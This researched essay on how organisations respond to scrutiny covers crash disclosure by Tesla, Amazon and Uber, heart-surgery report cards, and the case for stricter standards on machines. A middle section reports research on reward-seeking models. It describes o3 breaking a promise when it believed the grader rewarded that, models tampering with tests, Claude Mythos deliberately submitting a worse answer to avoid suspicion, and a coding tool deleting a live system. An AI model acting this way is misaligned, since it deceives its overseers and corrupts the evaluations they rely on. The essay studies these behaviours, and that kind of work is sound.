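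Tesla's other behavior gives mixed evidence about its motives. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company also withheld its answers to 21 questions from NHTSA about whether the car meets those standards. Tesla has hidden accounts of crashes for which other drivers were to blame, too, and both choices suggest a general habit of secrecy. But Electrek notes that Tesla did give details of a fatal crash in Katy, Texas, when they showed that the driver had overridden the system. A company that releases details when they help it and withholds them when they may not will produce a misleading record, even if every request for confidentiality is lawful.

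NHTSA could limit this. In a letter from Senator Markey's office (2026), two senators pointed out that the agency's chief counsel reviews confidentiality claims and appears able to reject them. They asked why the agency lets Tesla redact these details.

Late reports raise a different suspicion, that a company delayed disclosing a crash. An NHTSA investigation file (2026) includes a fatal Tesla crash on November 28, 2023, which Tesla reported seven months later, on June 27, 2024. The reporting deadline starts only when a company learns of a crash, so the dates alone don't show whether Tesla delayed its report or learned of the crash late.

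### Relabeling and relocation

A company can also acknowledge a failure but attribute it to something other than AI. In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud business went down after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes. The outage lasted 13 hours, according to *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, The Decoder's summary of Financial Times reporting. Amazon blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It said the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions.

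Both explanations can be true. Someone gave the tool more access than it should have had, and the tool used that access to delete the system. A person with the same access might not have done so, which means "user error" only partly explains the outage. But Amazon's explanation led to a sensible remedy, because the company now requires a second person to review such changes, whether a person or an AI proposes them. An incident database would need a label for the outage, and under Amazon's label it would count as human error.

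A second dispute followed in March 2026, after several outages on Amazon's shopping site. A briefing note for an internal meeting listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents", according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the reference to AI was deleted before the meeting, citing the Financial Times, which had seen both versions.

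Amazon said that only one of the incidents discussed at the meeting involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal guide. The deletion is suspicious, but an editor could also have removed the phrase because it was wrong. Without the incident records, this isn't a proven case of relabeling. Still, Amazon described the cause of the one incident as "unrelated to AI" although it began with an AI tool's bad advice, which shows how much discretion a company has in assigning causes to its own failures.

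A company can also report fewer failures by defining them narrowly. According to the senators' letter, Tesla's safety statistics for Full Self-Driving count a crash only if the system was active within five seconds before impact, while NHTSA uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes the wheel eight seconds before a collision, NHTSA would count the crash as involving driver assistance and Tesla would not. A short window is defensible because a driver who has had control for eight seconds may be the one who made the mistake, but it also excludes crashes in which the software created a danger the driver could not escape.

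Companies can also move to places with lighter rules. In December 2016, Uber began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco without the permit that California required, arguing that its cars did not need one because a person supervised them. California revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber sent them to Arizona, which did not require a similar permit or the reports that came with it. An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018.

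Uber's move shows that a company may leave a state to avoid its rules, but not that Uber wanted to hide crashes. Uber objected to the permit as a whole, and it got one a few months later to resume testing in California. The move also didn't conceal the fatal crash, because police respond to a death on a public road in any state. It would have done more to hide the minor failures that only California required companies to report.

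### Companies that disclose anyway

Heavy scrutiny does not always lead companies to hide failures. Waymo, one of the most closely watched companies, files full accounts of its crashes and voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. But Waymo's record is good, so publishing it attracts passengers and reassures regulators. In the model, this makes disclosure a net benefit to Waymo. A company with a worse record would have less reason to disclose as much.

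The timing of OpenAI's disclosures also fits the model. The company acknowledged its role in the Hugging Face intrusion and the wiki incident only after outsiders had publicized each one, when staying silent had become riskier. However, two incidents are not enough to establish a motive.

Disclosures that make a company look worse than silent rivals are better evidence of candor. When OpenAI and Anthropic were the only developers that had publicly disclosed a model escaping containment, they risked seeming more careless than competitors that had disclosed nothing. Companies may accept that risk because they want to warn others, build trust with regulators or support their case for new rules. These motives vary between companies and can change with the leadership.

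All these cases share a selection problem, since the public learns of a concealed failure only when concealment fails. Suppose 100 companies each hide a failure, with a 20% chance of exposure. A company that discloses loses 20 (D), and one that is caught hiding loses that plus another 10 (F). The 20 that are caught lose 30 each and the other 80 lose nothing, so the average loss is 6, compared with 20 if they had all disclosed. But someone who studied only the known cases would see 20 companies that each lost 30, and would wrongly conclude that companies lose less by disclosing.

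Cruise may therefore be an unusual case, remembered because its concealment was so clumsy. But a lack of reported failures doesn't prove that a company is hiding them, since it may have none to report. Measuring how people respond to scrutiny requires records that cover everyone affected, even if the people being judged don't want to count them.

### How surgeons responded to report cards

Researchers had records of that kind when New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery. New York released figures for each hospital from December 1990 and for each surgeon from 1992. Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. The states adjusted the figures for how ill patients were, but surgeons can often see risks that the adjustment misses. A surgeon could therefore improve a published score by turning away the riskiest patients.

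Suppose a surgeon is offered 100 patients. Eighty are fairly healthy and have a 1% risk of dying after surgery, and 20 are very ill and have a 10% risk. Operating on everyone would lead to 2.8 deaths on average. If the surgeon refuses the 20 sickest, the death rate on the report card falls from 2.8% to 1%. But if the refused patients have a 15% risk of dying without surgery, three of them will die on average, and total deaths will rise from 2.8 to 3.8.

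Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better*, looked for this by studying about 1.8 million elderly heart attack patients from 1987 to 1994, including those who never had surgery. A heart attack usually puts a person in the nearest suitable hospital whatever the surgeons there would prefer, so report cards could hardly change who was in the sample. The researchers compared trends in the two states with trends elsewhere:

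effect = change in New York and Pennsylvania − change in other states

Patients who had bypass surgery in the two states were healthier than those who had it earlier. At non-teaching hospitals, average hospital spending on these patients in the year before admission, a sign of how ill they had been, fell by about 17% relative to the trend elsewhere, while at teaching hospitals it stayed roughly the same. The share of heart attack patients who had bypass surgery within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of 13.1%, but the whole increase came from patients who had not been in hospital the year before.

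Among patients who had been in hospital that year, the rate of readmission with heart failure rose by just over two percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks also increased. The evidence on deaths was weaker. One version of the analysis showed a significant increase of 0.8 points among these sicker patients, but another did not. Hospital spending rose by about 4% for the average patient. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

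Earlier studies had credited New York's report cards with large improvements. Dranove and colleagues reproduced that result when they looked only at patients who had bypass surgery, whose death rate fell by about one percentage point. They attributed the drop to surgeons operating on healthier people. A regulator relying on the published scores would therefore have seen progress while the sickest patients were getting worse care.

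In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

The comparison is valid only if nothing else changed in New York and Pennsylvania at the same time. The main results held when the researchers compared the two states with only three nearby ones, though some became weaker. One benefit of the report cards was that more of the sickest heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which were probably better equipped to treat them. The data end in 1994, too early to capture slow improvements in surgery.

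A later study by Chen and Meinecke also found that public report cards led to both patient selection and better care, according to a summary by Healthcare Economist (2012). Healthcare Economist cautions that surgeons' choice of patients is hard to separate from patients' choice of surgeons, because both happen at the same time. It also suggests that report cards have little effect on either selection or care unless the public can see them. Publicity may therefore motivate surgeons both to improve and to game the scores.

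These surgeons could improve their records without falsifying any deaths, so the study is only weak evidence about lying. It is strong evidence that people under scrutiny change which cases get counted. Companies and hospitals that use AI have similar options. A robotaxi operator judged on crashes per mile can keep its cars off difficult streets, and a hospital can send only clear scans to an AI whose accuracy it reports. Avoiding hard cases is sometimes right. A robotaxi that stays off an icy road may prevent a crash, but a patient refused surgery still has a failing heart. To judge whether avoiding a case was right, an evaluator needs to know what happened after the company or hospital turned it away.

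## Can training away visible misbehavior leave hidden misbehavior in place?

Heart surgeons could improve their published scores by choosing healthier patients. An AI developer can unintentionally end up with a similarly flattering record because of how it corrects a model's behavior. Developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The grader may be a person, another AI model or a set of software tests. Training does not directly discourage failures the grader misses, because the model loses no points for them. Experiments show that such training can make a model's behavior depend more on what it expects the grader to reward. How much hidden misbehavior this has left in released models has to be inferred.

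### What the grader cannot see

Suppose a coding model fakes its results 100 times in a fixed set of tasks, and graders catch 60 of these failures. The developer trains the model against the failures graders can see, and on the same tasks they then catch only 6. The measured failure rate has fallen by 90%. If the other 54 failures are really gone, the true rate has fallen by 54%. But if in 20 of those 54 cases the model has learned to fake results in a way that graders miss, the true rate has fallen by only 34%.

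| Situation | Graders see | Graders miss | Total | Measured fall | True fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 40 | 100 | | |
| 54 visible failures disappear | 6 | 40 | 46 | 90% | 54% |
| 20 of the 54 return in unseen form | 6 | 60 | 66 | 90% | 34% |

Graders missed 40% of the failures before training and 91% in the last row. Even if all 54 failures had returned in a form the graders missed, the developer would still have measured a 90% improvement. The developer may sincerely believe its figures, unlike a company that conceals a crash.

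Training can also work better than in the table. If the model learned a general rule against faking results, the failures that graders miss would become rarer too, and a 90% fall in both kinds would leave only 10 failures. The outcome depends on whether the model has learned that rule or just a more accurate idea of what the grader checks. Either would produce the same behavior wherever the grader can see it, so the developer's scores cannot distinguish them.

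### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), by researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, presents a way to separate the two. The researchers define "reward-seeking" as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, and they measured it by changing those beliefs.

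They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards a certain coding style and users who prefer the alternative. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers compared how often each used the first style, A:

grader gap = rate of A when the grader prefers A − rate of A when users prefer A

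A positive gap means the model follows the grader more than users, and a negative gap means the opposite. The researchers did not simply state the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model may recognize such a statement as a test.

To check the method, they trained three models: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. It was less reliable on three other sets of tasks, where the model trained to please users seemed to lean slightly toward the grader.

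Højmark and colleagues then tested OpenAI's o3 model at four stages of a training run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favor grew as training went on, whether the grader's preference conflicted with what users wanted, what OpenAI's leadership wanted or what a fictional European law required. The model's preferences among those three changed little. The gap grew clearly on some sets of tasks, but the results were mixed on others.

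Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or that the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

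| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Someone who tested only the copies that believed the grader rewarded honesty would have concluded that training made the model more honest, since their rate of broken promises fell from 24% to 9%. Among the copies with the opposite belief, the rate more than doubled. The late-stage model had broken its promise about 87% of the time before it was trained on any documents, so the documents had not taught it to be dishonest. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty had suppressed dishonesty that was already there. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

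Training that rewards cheating can strengthen this tendency. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, had trained two models on programming tasks in a way that led them to tamper with the tests instead of solving the problems. On one coding style, the average grader gap was 86 points for the cheating version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gaps were 15 and 2 points.

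The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 may not have learned to follow its grader, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs effectively. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model would be ambiguous in this way, because they needed many attempts to get the method working. Still, the failed replication is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning has this effect.

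### More varied training could make it worse

One possible remedy is to train the model on a wider range of tasks, including some that expose the failures graders used to miss. This should help against a narrow bad habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, but may not help against a general strategy of working out what the grader wants.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking.

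Suppose a developer runs 10,000 training attempts, split evenly among different kinds of task. With 10 kinds, a habit that works on only one kind can be rewarded up to 1,000 times. With 1,000 kinds, it can be rewarded only up to 10 times. A strategy that works on every kind can be rewarded up to 10,000 times in either case, so its advantage over narrow habits grows as tasks become more varied. But honestly trying to do what the user wants is also a general strategy, so the calculation does not show that training would favor reward-seeking over it.

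An earlier analysis, *Physics of RL*, used a simplified model to reach a similar hypothesis, that enough variety in training could make reward-seeking dominant even if it was very rare at the start. The model is too simple to show how much variety this would take in a real developer's training.

Højmark and colleagues argue in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of their study, that training against misbehavior may change only a model's beliefs about what is rewarded and leave its underlying preferences intact. Their o3 experiments could not test this, because the versions they used had received no safety training.

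### When graders read the model's reasoning

Developers can't tell from scores alone why a model behaved well, but they can sometimes tell from its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act or answer. One late-stage version of o3 reasoned that its grader would fail an honest answer, then decided to make a promise and break it. In 2025, OpenAI found that penalizing suspect reasoning can teach a model to hide its intentions while it keeps misbehaving. Developers therefore have good reason not to show this reasoning to graders during training.

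In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally let some of the AI graders used to train its recent models read the models' reasoning. It discovered this only after building a system to detect such mistakes and running it on past training. Outsiders had no way to see the error. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research had earlier praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding it.

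OpenAI concluded that the accident was unlikely to have done much damage, and gave three main kinds of evidence:

- Seeing the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the scores that graders gave.
- A measure of how well monitors can detect misbehavior from a model's reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training. For one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training and found no effect on this measure.
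- In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately let graders see the reasoning and found little change in the properties it examined. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models.

Redwood Research checked this evidence and mostly agreed. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the accident would otherwise have caused about deploying the models. The remaining concern is about rare statements that an average would not reveal.

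Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking had mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the training attempts that these graders scored, and the graders marked it down only then. The graders scored 1.5% of all attempts, so they would have penalized the model for this in 15 of every million attempts. The model could have learned to stop mentioning the desire without losing it, and the overall measure of its reasoning would barely have changed. The reviewer thought it plausible but unlikely (perhaps 3%) that the accident had led the models to suppress such statements.

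The reviewer argued that OpenAI's training is so extensive that even a tiny share of it could exceed the amount used in most research on this problem. But the reviewer put this share at 150 per million, which is ten times too high and overstates the pressure on the model. Correcting the figure weakens the argument but does not refute it, because OpenAI keeps the scale of its training secret. OpenAI's separate experiments are reassuring about the properties they covered, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, but a rare admission of a bad motive could disappear more easily than those properties.

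Even in the worrying scenario, a monitor would probably catch many harmful actions, because the model would need to reason about how to carry them out. The main loss would be early warning of its motives. The review also notes that the evidence would not convince someone who suspected OpenAI of selective reporting, because some of the company's assurances rested on information it did not share.

Anthropic had made the same mistake. According to the review, graders had access to the reasoning in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for its Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 models. Preventing such accidents would not guarantee honest reasoning. Training a new model on an older one's output can pass on misleading habits, and rewarding only final answers can also change how a model reasons.

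### What this implies for deployed models

Some evidence comes from models closer to those that people use. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos, which describes a model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers to a task. It then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic found internal signs that the model was aware of a grader it never mentioned. This finding shows only that a model's written reasoning can be incomplete, because being aware of a grader is not misbehavior.

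Nobody has published the o3 experiment on a model that has had its full safety training. That training might reduce the tendency or just make it harder to see. Anyone judging deployed models therefore has to weigh many kinds of indirect evidence, as Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) tries to do. The report argues that severe, pervasive misalignment, in which a model consistently pursues aims its developer did not intend, is very unlikely to have gone undetected in Anthropic's models. It also acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

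Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was probably low as of July 2026, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

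METR based this relatively brief review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. Based on examples missing from the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's doubt about the methods matters even though it agreed with the conclusion. Suppose a reviewer initially puts the chance of a high risk at 10%, and the tests give a reassuring result 95% of the time when the risk is low. If they also give one 80% of the time when the risk is high, a reassuring result lowers the reviewer's estimate only to about 8.6%. If they give one just 10% of the time when the risk is high, the estimate falls to about 1.2%. A model that behaves well whenever it expects to be graded makes a reassuring result more likely even when the risk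 is high, so the result is weaker evidence that the risk is low.

Limited capabilities are also reassuring only temporarily. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

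## Is a stricter standard for machines justified?

The debate often merges the question of how closely to inspect a machine's errors with the question of how low its error rate must be before anyone may use it. The best arguments for treating machines more strictly support closer inspection. If an AI model may behave well only when it detects signs that it is being graded, for example, even its small errors deserve a close look. These arguments give much less support to requiring near-perfection, which can keep out machines that are safer than the people they would replace and would probably lead to more deaths where the alternative is a human driver.

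### The case against a double standard

In *Robophobia*, Woods, a law professor at the University of Arizona, defines the term as a bias against robots, algorithms and other nonhuman decision-makers. Woods objects to this bias because people get hurt when they choose a worse human over a better machine, not because it is unfair to machines. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, Arizona's governor shut down Uber's testing there. Crashes involving human drivers killed 1,010 people in the state that year, and the governor announced no policy change in response.

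Woods thinks people should always ask what the alternative to a machine is. Computerized flight controls introduced new dangers, such as complacent pilots, but made flying much safer overall. Press coverage of Amazon's abandoned hiring algorithm gave no evidence that it was more biased than the recruiters who kept screening applicants. Woods also cites a survey in which judges held an autonomous car more responsible than a human-driven car for the same conduct and awarded the victim more in damages. Because it surveyed judges, it is closer to a real court than most experiments on blame, though the cases were hypothetical.

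The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin makes a similar argument about robotaxis in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (2026), writing that the double standard "allows people to die" by slowing the adoption of safer technology. Nearly all drivers think they are better than average, so they compare a robotaxi with an idealized version of themselves. When a power outage darkened traffic signals across a third of San Francisco in December 2025, videos of stalled Waymo cars spread widely. Waymo later reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections, and nobody was hurt. Slotkin contrasts this with the roughly 115 Americans who die in crashes on an average day.

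That figure is a little high for 2025. *Driverless Cars and Human Error* (Defant, 2026) quotes NHTSA's early estimate of 36,640 road deaths that year, or about 100 a day. The contrast is also between one fleet in one city and every driver in the country, so crash rates per mile are a better basis for the argument.

Some of Woods's evidence is weak too. Woods cites Tesla's own figures for driver assistance, but admits they would be better compared with figures for similar new cars. Woods also cites an early police view that Herzberg's death was unavoidable, which later federal findings about Uber's software undercut. Waymo's much lower rate of injury crashes better supports Woods's conclusion. The basic problem is that people can identify a machine's victims but not those who are alive because a robotaxi replaced a worse driver.

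### What waiting for perfect cars could cost

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a research organization, tried to count those people by modeling 500 possible futures. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of those futures in detail.

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers can first buy the cars | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
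| Cars become nearly perfect | 2035 | By 2040 |
| Cars account for 80% of US miles | After 40 years | After 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths in this comparison. The stricter policy delays nearly perfect cars by only about five years, so most of the additional deaths seem to come from the late start. Buyers take decades to replace their cars, and under the stricter policy they start switching 20 years later. The results were similar in the other futures. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* quotes the full report as finding that early introduction saved more lives over the short term in nearly all conditions, and over the long term in all of them.

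These were scenarios, not forecasts, and the early one did not happen. Driverless cars arrived in robotaxi fleets instead of being sold to the public, and the fleets are still tiny. Defant's death count and death rate for 2024 imply that Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles that year. At that rate, the whole country drives 271 million miles, Waymo's driverless total up to June 2026, in about 45 minutes.

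The model also assumes that cars improve faster when more of them are on the road. Kalra warned that a backlash against one crash could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life of all, and thought the right threshold probably lay somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. (Kalra's spouse was then president of a company developing autonomous vehicles. RAND disclosed this and said it had not influenced the work.)

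A rough formula shows when delay matters most:

lives lost per year of delay = road deaths × share of miles automated × reduction in deaths per mile

With 36,640 road deaths a year and a tenth of all miles automated, delaying cars that are 10% safer than human drivers would lead to about 370 avoidable deaths a year, and delaying cars that are 80% safer would lead to about 2,900. Demanding perfection therefore does more harm as the machines approach it.

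### One fault in thousands of cars

The strongest reason to treat machines differently is correlated failure. A driver who never checks the blind spot endangers the people around one car, but investigating an equivalent fault in a fleet's software can prevent far more crashes:

crashes prevented per year = crashes per car per year from the fault × cars with the fault × chance of a fix

Suppose a fault makes a car crash once every 20 years, and a $100,000 investigation has a 50% chance of leading to a fix.

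| | One driver | Fleet of 3,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes the fault causes per year | 0.05 | 150 |
| Crashes prevented per year | 0.025 | 75 |
| Cost per crash prevented in the first year | $4 million | About $1,300 |

Many robotaxi crashes reveal no software fault because someone else hit the car. But even if only one investigation in 100 uncovered a shared fault, investigating a robotaxi crash would prevent 30 times as many crashes on average as investigating a human driver's crash. This advantage applies mainly to the first crash of each kind, because another full investigation adds little once engineers understand the fault.

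Cars that share software can all crash at once, though sharing software does not by itself make a fleet more dangerous on average. If the software in 3,000 cars worked perfectly except for a 5% chance each year of a bad update that made every car crash once, the fleet would average 150 crashes a year. Three thousand drivers with different bad habits could cause just as many, but the fleet would have no crashes in most years and 3,000 in a few. It would have about a 60% chance of going ten years without a crash, so even a crash-free decade would be weak evidence that this danger was absent. In practice, the company could stop the fleet after the first few crashes, provided that someone was investigating them.

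*Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2021) discusses a disaster of this kind in aviation, involving the Boeing 737 Max, whose stability software relied heavily on a single sensor. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the sensor failed, the software pushed the nose down, and 189 people died. Less than five months later, the same software contributed to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 Max that killed 157. Regulators around the world then grounded the model, which would make no sense after two unrelated pilot errors.

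The shared weakness can also lie outside the software. During the San Francisco outage, Waymo's cars treated dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation. According to Slotkin, the requests came faster than staff could answer them. Testing one car at one dark intersection would not have revealed the problem.

### Strange errors, corporate power and responsibility

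Machines also fail in unfamiliar ways. A driving test needs to sample only a few skills because examiners know roughly what else a person who passes can do. Someone who can merge into traffic will almost certainly realize that they have run somebody over. Cruise's robotaxi could handle city traffic but did not detect the pedestrian beneath it. Performance on ordinary tasks therefore predicts performance on rare ones less reliably for machines than for people, and a bizarre but harmless error may be the first sign of a serious gap in a machine's abilities. Strange errors are worth investigating for this reason, but their strangeness is not evidence that the machine does more harm overall.

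Woods accepts two further reasons for caution. One is that the company behind a widely used algorithm may gain too much power with too little accountability, even if the algorithm serves its users well. A lower error rate would not solve this and might make it worse, because people would depend more on the company.

The other argument is that the benefits may be unevenly spread. Suppose robotaxis cut a city's road deaths from 100 to 60 a year but raise pedestrian deaths from 20 to 30. Pedestrians could reasonably object to a rule based only on the total. This argument does bear on whether to allow a machine at all, but it supports setting an acceptable error rate for each group, which is much less strict than requiring perfection.

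Responsibility is harder to settle, because courts can fine or imprison a person, but punishing software would achieve nothing. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) reply in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that people need penalties because their motives can lead them astray, while a machine cannot be given an incentive to behave badly. The later experiments on reward-seeking weaken this reply, since reinforcement learning can reward a model for breaking a promise or tampering with tests. The companies that build and run machines also have commercial motives.

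Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that designers bear more responsibility for what an algorithm does because its design is much easier to change than a human brain. But holding a company accountable requires evidence linking a harmful result to one of its choices, and only an inspection is likely to produce that evidence.

### Should machines have to explain themselves better than people do?

Zerilli and colleagues argue that people who call for transparent algorithms often overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Nobody asks loan officers or judges to explain what happened in their brains. A loan officer may favor a well-dressed applicant and sincerely believe that the decision was about income. Judges give reasons for their rulings, but appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's impression of whether a witness was credible.

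Zerilli and colleagues want algorithms to give the kind of reasons people give, such as which factors counted most or what would have changed the outcome. In one example they borrow, a driver learns from an insurer's software that they would have qualified for the cheapest tier if they had done no more than 10% of their driving at night. The driver can understand, dispute or act on that explanation, which would be difficult with a list of the software's internal settings.

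Critics of a stricter standard worry that asking more of machines than of people could keep better tools out of use. In 2018, a UK House of Lords committee said that some uses of neural networks might have to wait until the networks could explain their decisions thoroughly. The British Psychological Society describes a similar argument by researchers who think we "delude ourselves" that we understand human decision-makers. It adds that the argument depends on clear evidence that the algorithm is more accurate. An essay on Verfassungsblog, a site for debate on constitutional law, also supports keeping the human standard, because a government agency that must explain a decision in ordinary language remains fully responsible for it, however much software it used.

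Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a double standard for transparency with two arguments. The first uses the 737 Max. An explanation in terms of human-style reasons would be that the software "believed" the plane's nose was too high and "decided" to push it down. That explanation omits the crucial fact that one broken sensor could produce the false belief. Investigators needed an explanation of the design, which they can usually get for software but not for a brain. The second argument starts from a principle both sides accept, that decisions should be as transparent as is reasonably feasible. Since more transparency is feasible for algorithms than for humans, Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that people should by default expect more of it from algorithms.

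Günther and Kasirzadeh's second argument is that some algorithms' decisions have no human-style reasons behind them. An image classifier might recognize a dog from a mathematical combination of pixel values that matches no everyday concept. Software can generate a simpler explanation, but nobody may be able to check whether it reflects what the classifier did. Günther and Kasirzadeh would then explain the design instead. This is less convincing, because someone with a complete list of a network's settings might still not know why it missed a particular dog. Testing it on many more pictures would probably reveal more.

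The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they have different audiences in mind. A rejected applicant needs a reason they can challenge, and the human standard is a sensible minimum for that, but a crash investigator needs to know which part failed and where else it is installed. Zerilli and colleagues also say that the level of auditing should depend on the stakes, not on whether a person or a machine decides. By that principle, software in 3,000 cars should get more scrutiny than one driver, and so should a training manual used by 3,000 truck drivers.

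They concede that a double standard would probably be justified if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. Regulators might then reasonably push the technology to perform as well as it could.

Algorithms may already be easier than people to inspect for discrimination. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue that it is often extremely hard to prove that a person discriminated, because motives are hidden and people can invent reasons afterward. An auditor can examine what an algorithm was built to predict, which data it learned from and how its output changes when an applicant's details change. This is how researchers traced the health software's bias against Black patients to its use of predicted costs.

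Kleinberg and colleagues stress that these benefits depend on companies keeping the data and letting others examine it. Their argument is usually made in favor of using algorithms, but it also supports inspecting them more closely than people, because the same effort reveals more about an algorithm than about a person.

### Inspecting closely without demanding perfection

Someone can accept all these reasons for inspection and still allow machines that make mistakes. In a hypothetical city, human drivers injure 1,000 people a year, and robotaxis could do all the driving with 20% fewer injuries. Investigating crashes would then let engineers remove a tenth of the remaining injuries each year.

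| Policy | Injuries over five years |
|---|---|
| Keep human drivers and wait for nearly perfect cars | 5,000 |
| Allow robotaxis but do not investigate their crashes | 4,000 |
| Allow robotaxis and investigate their crashes | About 3,280 |

If a nearly perfect car appeared in the sixth year, the city could still switch to it. Early use would be a mistake mainly if it slowed the development of better cars or caused the kind of backlash Kalra feared.

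Woods would go further and allow machines that are worse than people if they are very likely to improve soon. If the city's robotaxis started out 20% more dangerous than human drivers and improved by a tenth each year, they would become safer in the third year, and by the end of the fifth they would have caused fewer injuries in total than human drivers would have. At half that rate of improvement, the city would have about 430 extra injuries after five years. Many of the victims would be people who never agreed to the experiment, and the forecast of rapid improvement would probably come from a company that wanted to sell cars. The policy would be hard to defend without close checks that the improvement was real.

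A strict threshold is also difficult to verify in advance. RAND's release, *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017), cites earlier research finding that proving safety by road testing before deployment would take decades or longer. At the 2024 US death rate, a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 11 years, and a major software update could make the earlier miles less relevant. Regulators therefore have to gather much of their evidence after the cars are in use. A recall query like the one covering 2,895 Waymo cars lets them examine a fault closely without automatically taking the cars off the road.

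Streetsblog USA called the human safety bar "way-too-low" in a July 2026 headline. A city could reasonably require robotaxis to do better than the average driver without demanding perfection, since that average includes drunk drivers. It could also raise the requirement as the cars improved.

Some demands for perfection are impossible for anyone to meet. Woods cites work by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan showing that different definitions of fairness can conflict. Suppose a court uses a score to label defendants high or low risk. In each of two groups, 60% of those labeled high risk reoffend, as do 20% of those labeled low risk. If 40% of the first group and 24% of the second reoffend overall, the score must label half of the first group high risk but only a tenth of the second. Among people who would not have reoffended, it then wrongly labels 33% of the first group and 5% of the second.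 The score is fair in that each label means the same risk in both groups, but unfair in that it wrongly labels people high risk much more often in the first. A judge who sorted defendants as accurately as the score would face the same conflict.

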